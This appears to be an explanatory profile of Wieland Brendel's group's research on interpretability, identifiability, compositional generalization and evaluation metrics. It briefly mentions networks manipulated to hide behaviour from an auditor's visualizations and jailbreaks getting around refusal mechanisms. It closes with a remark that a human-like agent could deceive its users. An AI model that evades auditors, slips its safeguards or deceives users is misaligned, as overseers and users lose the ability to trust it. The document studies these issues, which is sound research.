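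A company could use such a trick to hide something from an auditor, but few networks are likely to contain one. Geirhos and colleagues therefore also examined an unmanipulated GoogLeNet. They visualized units in the last layer, where each unit corresponds to a known category, and recorded how earlier layers responded to these images. In the first two thirds of the network, a visualization for "cat" produced activations about as different from those for cat photographs as photographs of unrelated things did. The similarity rose only in the last third. An artificial image can evidently activate the same unit as a photograph even though earlier layers process the two differently, but the check covered only one network's last layer.

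Geirhos and colleagues also prove a limit on what any such method can guarantee. Suppose a unit's activation ranges from 0 to 10, and feature visualization has found the images that produce these two values. Without looking at them, one can guess 5 for every other image and never be wrong by more than 5. Looking at them cannot guarantee a smaller error, because for any unit in a neural network there could be another with the same two extreme images and very different activations in between. One cannot even be sure whether a new image's activation is closer to 0 or to 10.

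The proof covers a worst case, and the 82% accuracy in the first experiment shows that real units are more predictable. It shows that a visualization alone can't be relied on when nothing else is known about the network. The advice is therefore to use visualizations for exploration and to combine them with other evidence, such as real photographs.

### Three claims about refusal

In February 2026 Brendel and five co-authors extended the argument to language models in the position paper *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller et al., 2026). They argue that researchers often draw stronger conclusions about cause and effect than their experiments allow. They use the computer scientist Judea Pearl's three-step "causal ladder" and illustrate it with a model that refuses harmful requests.

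The weakest claim is that an activation predicts refusal. Researchers can establish this by recording activations for many prompts and training a classifier on them to tell refusals from compliant answers. But the activation may not affect whether the model refuses. For example, an earlier layer might detect that a prompt mentions weapons and separately affect both the activation and the refusal.

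A stronger claim is that changing the activation changes how often the model refuses. To show this, researchers have to overwrite the activation and measure the refusal rate. Even if the rate changes, that doesn't prove they have found the only mechanism behind refusal, or that the effect will hold for new jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards.

The strongest claim is that, in a single case, the model complied with a harmful prompt but would have refused it if the activation had been different. An average over many prompts cannot establish that. If an intervention raises the refusal rate from a hypothetical 20% to 60%, the model still complies with 40% of the prompts, and this one may be among them.

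However, a neural network, unlike a patient, can be run again on the same input with one activation changed. This seems to answer the question about the single case, at least if the model's output involves no randomness. Joshi and colleagues hold that such a claim also requires a model of what stays fixed when the activation changes. But they say it is an open question when overwriting an activation gives the same answer as a full counterfactual analysis, so the third step may be easier to reach in neural networks than their general warnings suggest.

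They argue that the distinction matters for safety because methods that work in the lab often fail elsewhere. For example, edits to a model's knowledge can disappear when someone rephrases the question, and classifiers trained on activations can fail on unfamiliar data. A developer who relies on such a method to prevent harm needs to know why it works and when it will fail.

The team checked 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers for this mismatch. Of the 185 it could score, 53.5% used language that could be read as stronger than the evidence. Most of these were one step too high on the ladder, typically because researchers had changed some activations and then described the result as "the circuit" for a behaviour. About 12% were two steps too high.

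The figure is rough. Language models scored the claims and agreed only moderately about how strong each one was. The team did not choose the papers at random. It also counted "encodes" as the strongest kind of claim, although many researchers use the word to mean only that information is present. It ignored hedges when scoring. Treating the most conventional phrases as harmless lowers the figure to 47%. Joshi and colleagues say the study measures how readers could misunderstand papers, not whether the findings are wrong.

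### Why a perfect reconstruction is not enough

Even the right kind of experiment may produce results that fit several answers. Identifiability is the question of whether only one answer fits the evidence, ignoring differences that do not matter. The group also studies identifiability as a basis for generalization.

Suppose a network describes a sound clip with two numbers, 3 for speech and 1 for music. Their sum, 4, and their difference, 2, carry the same information, because half of 4 + 2 is 3 and half of 4 − 2 is 1. A program could rebuild the clip equally well from either pair, so a perfect reconstruction does not show which pair is meaningful. Listing music before speech or measuring speech in other units would be harmless, but mixing the two matters because someone who turned down the "sum" to remove speech would also change the music.

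More varied data can help. If the speech rises from 3 to 5 while the music stays at 1, the first description changes in one number, but the second changes in both, to 6 and 4. This is a reason to prefer the first, assuming that natural changes usually affect few things at once. But if speech and music always rise together, say to 4 and 2, the sum becomes 6 and the difference remains 2. Only one number changes in the second description, so the same assumption leads to the wrong choice.

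The problem affects sparse autoencoders, a widely used tool that rewrites a language model's activations as a list of feature values, most of them zero. Favoring zeros rules out some lists, but several different ones can still fit the activations about equally well. Joshi and colleagues also cite evidence that automatic scores of how interpretable these features are can be high even for random structure.

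### Is success on a task enough?

The interpretability researcher Neel Nanda and colleagues (2025) take a more practical view in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. As Joshi and colleagues summarise it, researchers should test methods on tasks where success would help with a real goal, and judge the methods by their results. If a method reliably catches a model's harmful behaviour, it may not matter whether anyone has found the one correct description of the model's insides.

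The position paper replies that success on a test task is informative only if it depends on something that also matters outside the test. For instance, classifiers built on sparse autoencoders have failed when the data changed. A clearer example comes from the group's own work on vision, where people did well with extreme test photographs but much worse with slightly less extreme ones.

That is a good argument against trusting one narrow test, but Nanda and colleagues could answer it by testing more widely. Identifiability has a similar weakness, because its guarantees hold only if their assumptions do, and someone still has to check those assumptions where the model will be used. The paper acknowledges that extensive testing partly addresses the problem, and leaves for future work whether its framework can predict failures. So far, the framework has been better at explaining known failures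 than at showing how to prevent new ones.

### Are neurons clearer than they seemed?

The 2023 study assumed that networks store features in single units. Many researchers thought this was wrong, at least for language models, because they believed a typical neuron responds to unrelated concepts. If they were right, people may have found units hard to predict because single units were the wrong thing to study.

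Two recent findings make the assumption look more reasonable. Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that most individual neurons are understandable. He estimates that roughly 90% of the neurons in one open language model have one main role if positive and negative activations are treated separately. Anthropic's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (November 2026) reports that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once.

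Both results concern language models, and vision models may differ. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, Goodfire's chief technology officer, Dan Balsam, describes a rabbit feature in vision models that spans several dimensions, with the ears in one place and the face in another. He also regards the feed-forward layers, one of the main building blocks of modern networks, as fairly tractable already. In the 2023 study, the units tested in vision transformers, which are built much like language models, came from these layers. People found these units no easier to predict than GoogLeNet's.

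A neuron with one main job can still be unpredictable. It might respond only to dogs, but strongly to some and weakly to others for reasons that nobody can see. The new findings don't weaken the case against feature visualization, because an artificial image can mislead people even about a neuron with a single job. They would count against the group's broader pessimism if people who knew a neuron's job could also predict its response to inputs that activate it only moderately.

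## What does he think would make AI reliable?

Brendel's group wants models to recover the rules and parts that produce their data, and a theory that predicts when they will. On its Brendel Lab page, the group describes the goal as a rigorous foundation for "trustworthy generalization". Robustness tests can show that a model follows the wrong rule, but not which data and design would have led it to the right one. According to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Foundations of Machine Learning* page, the group's main tool for this is identifiability, the question of whether the evidence determines the answer, apart from harmless differences.

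### What a good test score leaves open

Brendel and five co-authors apply this question to large language models (LLMs) in *Understanding LLMs Requires More Than Statistical Generalization* (Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues, 2024). They argue that a model's score on ordinary test text is not enough to predict how it will respond to unfamiliar prompts.

A language model learns to predict how a text continues. The usual measure of its remaining error is

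$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_x p(x)\log\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}$$

where $p(x)$ is how often the text $x$ occurs and $q(x)$ is the probability that the model gives it. A text that never occurs adds nothing to the sum. The model can therefore continue an impossible prompt in any way at all without changing its score.

To demonstrate this, the team trained a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on strings such as "ab", "aabb" and "aaabbb". These strings follow two rules: they have as many a's as b's, and no a comes after a b. The prompt "abaa" breaks the second rule, but a model could still satisfy the first by adding "bb". The transformer satisfied the first rule on 43.7% of such prompts, averaged over 20 training runs, whereas an untrained one never did. The team then trained two more models, one with extra examples that encouraged the rule on these prompts and one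 with extra examples that discouraged it. All three models reached the same minimal test error but satisfied the rule at very different rates.

In real text, few prompts are impossible, but many are extremely rare. Reizinger and colleagues therefore add a proof about in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt. They start with a text distribution that has this ability and change only the preferred answers after certain long prompts. This removes the ability but hardly affects the score, because those prompts are so rare. They also cite an experiment in which language models with equal test error differed by 10% in accuracy after fine-tuning (further training for a particular task).

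The reasoning is the same as for the network that sorted stars and moons by position, and it applies to models of any size. But it shows only what could happen, not how often. The transformer often kept the first rule although its score did not require it, which the team credits to its inductive biases, the preferences that come from a model's design and training method. A developer can also test unfamiliar prompts directly, if someone thinks of the right ones.

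### Nine combinations that settle 25

In the abstract of his University of Freiburg lecture, Brendel says theory can already address two kinds of generalization, rule extraction and compositionality. He suggests that this theory could guide the design of future foundation models. The transformer's strings are an example of rule extraction. Compositional generalization means handling new combinations of familiar parts, and the group has developed its theory of this mostly for images.

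Suppose that five shapes come in five colours, and that a picture's brightness is the shape's contribution plus the colour's (the numbers here are invented). Measuring the circle in every colour and every shape in red takes nine pictures, shown in bold, and the other 16 brightnesses can be calculated from those.

| | Red | Blue | Green | Yellow | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | **10** | **7** | **12** | **15** | **18** |
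| Triangle | **13** | 10 | 15 | 18 | 21 |
| Square | **14** | 11 | 16 | 19 | 22 |
| Pentagon | **16** | 13 | 18 | 21 | 24 |
| Hexagon | **11** | 8 | 13 | 16 | 19 |

If shape $i$ contributes $a_i$ and colour $j$ contributes $b_j$, the brightness is $x_{ij}=a_i+b_j$, and therefore

$$x_{ij}=x_{i,\text{red}}+x_{\text{circle},j}-x_{\text{circle},\text{red}}$$

For the blue square, this gives 14 + 7 − 10 = 11. The measurements don't determine the separate contributions, because one could add 1 to every shape and subtract 1 from every colour, but this is harmless since every picture's total stays the same. The choice of the nine pictures does matter, because three shapes in three colours would give no information about the remaining two shapes and two colours.

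Suppose that shape and colour interact, so that the blue square has a brightness of 19 instead of 11. The nine measured pictures stay the same, so a model that fits them perfectly by simple addition will still predict 11. If each of the 16 unseen combinations can exceed the simple sum by its own amount, the only way to know their brightness is to measure them all.

Wiedemer, Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Generalization from First Principles*, turned this kind of reasoning into a theorem, with Brendel as a joint supervisor. They describe a picture as

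$$f(z)=C(\varphi_1(z_1),\ldots,\varphi_K(z_K))$$

where $z_k$ lists the properties of part $k$, $\varphi_k$ draws that part, and $C$ combines the drawings. If $C$ is a sum, a change to one part alters the picture in the same way whatever the other parts are. A model can then learn the effect in one setting and use it in another. If one part can hide another, the training pictures must also vary enough to show every pixel of the hidden part at least once.

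The theorem assumes that the model already has the correct $C$ and receives the true properties of every part with each training picture. The training pictures must include every version of each part, though not every combination, and the model must reproduce these pictures perfectly.

The team tested the theorem on small pictures of two simple shapes on a black canvas. Each network drew pictures from a list of the shapes' positions, sizes, colours and types. During training, one shape stayed at or near a standard setting while the other varied. The team scored the drawings with $R^2$, which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for always drawing the average picture. An ordinary network scored 0.948 on familiar combinations but −0.500 across all combinations. A network with the combining step built in scored 0.957 on familiar combinations and 0.951 across all of them. When the team left some positions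 of one shape out of the training pictures, this network failed at exactly those positions.

These results match the theorem closely, but camera images don't come with a list of their true properties or the rule for combining them. Wiedemer and colleagues think the rule is approximately known for objects in a scene or instruments in a piece of music, but not for language. One of their networks generalised even though it broke a condition of the theorem, so the conditions are sufficient but not necessary.

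### Parts that interact

Brady, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2024), in *Interaction Asymmetry*, dropped the two least realistic assumptions. Their model is not given the true properties and has to learn how the parts combine. Instead, they assume that parts of the same thing interact in more complex ways than parts of different things. A car can move along a street without changing the houses, but its front half cannot move without its rear half. Separate objects may still interact in simple ways, as when a shiny cube reflects a cylinder.

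The team grades interactions by their complexity. At the lowest level, two objects never affect the same pixel. At the next, both may affect it, but their effects add up. At the level after that, one object may change how strongly the other affects the pixel, though only in a restricted way. Pictures with interactions up to level $n$ have the form

$$f(z)=\sum_k f^k(z_k)+\sum_{|\alpha|\le n}c_\alpha z^\alpha$$

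The first sum contains each object's own contribution. The second is a polynomial that multiplies properties of different objects together and weights each product by a constant $c_\alpha$.

The coloured shapes show why a restricted interaction is manageable. Suppose the surplus brightness is always a constant $c$ times the number of corners times a colour number, which is 0 for red and 2 for blue. Circles have no corners and red counts as 0, so the nine original pictures have no surplus. A blue square with a surplus of 8 gives $8=c\times4\times2$, so $c=1$. If the colour numbers are known, this tenth picture is enough to work out the brightness of the other 15. A blue triangle would have a brightness of 10 without the surplus, so its actual brightness must be 10 + 1 × 3 × 2 = 16.

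Brady and colleagues proved that, for interactions up to $n=2$, a suitably restricted model will separate the objects and handle new combinations of them. They expect the same to hold for larger $n$. The proof requires, among other things, that a picture fully determines the properties of everything in it.

Their experiments tested only whether the model could separate objects, not whether it could handle new combinations of them. They trained a transformer to compress synthetic pictures into several "slots" and rebuild the pictures from them. One penalty discouraged interactions between slots, and another limited how much information the slots held. On flat shapes, the score for how well slots matched objects, out of 100, rose from 80.5 without penalties to 93.6 with both. On CLEVR6, a set of pictures of up to six solid objects with shadows and reflections, it rose from 92.7 to 96.5.

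However, the limit on information alone achieved 92.6 and 96.6, so the interaction penalty, which is the part that comes from the new principle, added almost nothing to this score. It helped slightly more in stopping several slots from influencing the same pixel. Brady and colleagues found that limiting information can sometimes reduce interactions by itself, which may explain why the interaction penalty added so little.

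Photographs from the web probably do not satisfy the theorem's assumptions. When a dog walks in front of a tree, some pixels switch abruptly from bark to fur, which the formula cannot reproduce exactly. The dog may also hide part of the tree, so the picture no longer determines everything in the scene. A model might still generalise well if the assumptions held approximately, but neither theorem gives a bound on its errors in that case.

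### Does a model have to generate images?

Most successful vision models use an encoder, which turns an image into an internal description. A decoder generates an image from such a description. In *Generation Is Required for Data-Efficient Perception* (Brady, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2025), Brendel and his co-authors argue that compositional generalization is much easier to build into a decoder than into an encoder.

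A designer can make a decoder add up the contributions of different objects, whatever the objects are. The designer cannot impose the matching restriction on an encoder in advance, because that restriction depends on what all possible images look like, including images the encoder was never shown. The shapes and colours roughly illustrate the difference, since addition is one simple rule for every combination, but no equally simple rule reads shape and colour off an image.

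To recognise something with a decoder, a model has to run it backwards. Brady and colleagues describe two ways to do this for a new combination. In search, the encoder makes a first guess, and the model adjusts the description until the decoder reproduces the image $x$ as closely as possible:

$$z^*=\arg\min_z\|x-\hat f(z)\|^2$$

In replay, the decoder generates new combinations of familiar parts, and the encoder trains on those images.

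The team tested both on PUG, a collection of photorealistic computer-generated images of animals against various backgrounds. They withheld some combinations from training and counted an answer as correct only if the model named everything in the image. Encoders trained from scratch were right at least 99.8% of the time on familiar combinations. On new pairings of a familiar animal and a familiar background, two supervised encoders scored almost zero and an unsupervised one scored 7.9%. The encoders scored 53–65% on new combinations of animal and texture, and 96–99.9% on new pairs of animals, which never overlapped in the images.

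Replay greatly improved accuracy on the new backgrounds, and search improved it further. Replay was impossible on the new textures because each slot held an animal together with its texture, but search still helped. This is the group's most realistic evidence for its theory of composition. The formula fits these images only approximately because the animals cover parts of the background, but a decoder can evidently help anyway. The scenes are simple and synthetic, though, and the team calls scaling up the method an open problem.

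The best argument against the paper's title comes from the same experiments, in which encoders with large-scale pretraining also did well on new backgrounds and textures without search or replay. More data can evidently replace a built-in restriction in part, so generation is not strictly required. A later version of the paper phrases the title as a question and acknowledges that the theory does not prove that generative methods generalise better in practice.

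Brady and colleagues reply that the pretrained encoders need more data to gain this ability. That matters if the aim is to learn from as little experience as a person does, as in the group's comparison of human and machine drivers, but less to a developer who has billions of images and only wants reliable results. A better argument for that developer is that a web-trained encoder may have been trained on similar combinations, as the group found with CLIP and drawings. Its success on PUG would then be weak evidence that it can handle combinations that are also rare on the web.

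### How would anyone know that a model has found the parts?

Researchers usually test whether a model has recovered the true parts by scoring it on synthetic data, for which they know the answer. Joshi, Saulus and colleagues, including Brendel, found in *Who Guards the Guardians?* (2026) that each standard score can mislead under common conditions.

The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) pairs each true factor with the number in the model's description that correlates with it most strongly, then averages the correlations. With many numbers and few examples, some will correlate with the factors by chance. In one test with half as many numbers as examples, pure noise scored 0.83 out of 1. If the true factors are strongly correlated, a description that mixes them all can score close to 1. A description that has lost every factor but one can even get a perfect score, because the average leaves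 out factors that aren't paired with a number.

The score can also be too low. For example, if a model stores an angle as a sine and a cosine, the two numbers together determine the angle, but neither tracks it perfectly alone. Another common score, $R^2$, is correctly about zero for noise. But it measures only whether the factors can be calculated from the description, so a model that stored the sum and difference of speech and music would get a perfect score without separating them.

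Joshi, Saulus and colleagues advise researchers to use far more examples than there are numbers in the description, and to report the score of a random description. They built their descriptions by hand to isolate the scores' faults, so the study does not show how many published results are wrong. These particular faults do not undermine the group's experiments on objects and animals, which used other measures.

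### What he has said about safety

Brendel's statements on safety mostly concern systems that fail or that nobody can explain. The interpretability statement for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems lists autonomous systems, healthcare and justice as safety-critical. Reizinger and colleagues also touch on misuse. They want to know what makes a model easy to fine-tune, partly so that developers can prevent others from fine-tuning it for harmful tasks.

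In work from the group, Wiedemer and colleagues expect better generalization to make models more reliable, but they warn that it may also spread biases in the data to new cases and make decisions harder to interpret and certify.

Under its programme on potential risks from advanced AI, the grant-maker Open Philanthropy recommended $590,000 over three years for Brendel's early-career research on robustness, which the funder described "as a means to improve AI safety". A brief search found no statement by Brendel on catastrophic risk from AI or on AI regulation.

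His part in a project on certifying medical AI is unclear. The University of Tübingen's *Safe AI systems and their certification in the healthcare sector* (2021) announced five million euros in funding from the Carl Zeiss Foundation and named the machine-learning researcher Matthias Hein as the project's speaker. Among other aims, the project is meant to develop guidelines for certifying AI in healthcare, according to the Carl Zeiss Foundation's *Certification and Foundations of SafeMachine Learning Systems in Healthcare* page. Cyber Valley's *Wieland Brendel* page lists an article on the project under related news but doesn't mention a role for him in it.

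The group also uses "aligned" differently from most AI safety researchers, who usually call a system aligned if it does what people intend. The lab page describes "human-aligned agents" that handle complex environments and decisions as humans do, and systems aligned with human capabilities. Brendel's Freiburg abstract also pairs "human-aligned" reasoning with reliability. Behavioural alignment, as measured by error consistency, is a narrower idea, because it compares only whether answers are right or wrong.

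A system can have either kind of alignment without the other. A scanner that finds tumours no doctor can see does what its users want, even though it makes different errors from theirs. An agent that saw and reasoned exactly like a person could still deceive its users, because people sometimes deceive each other.
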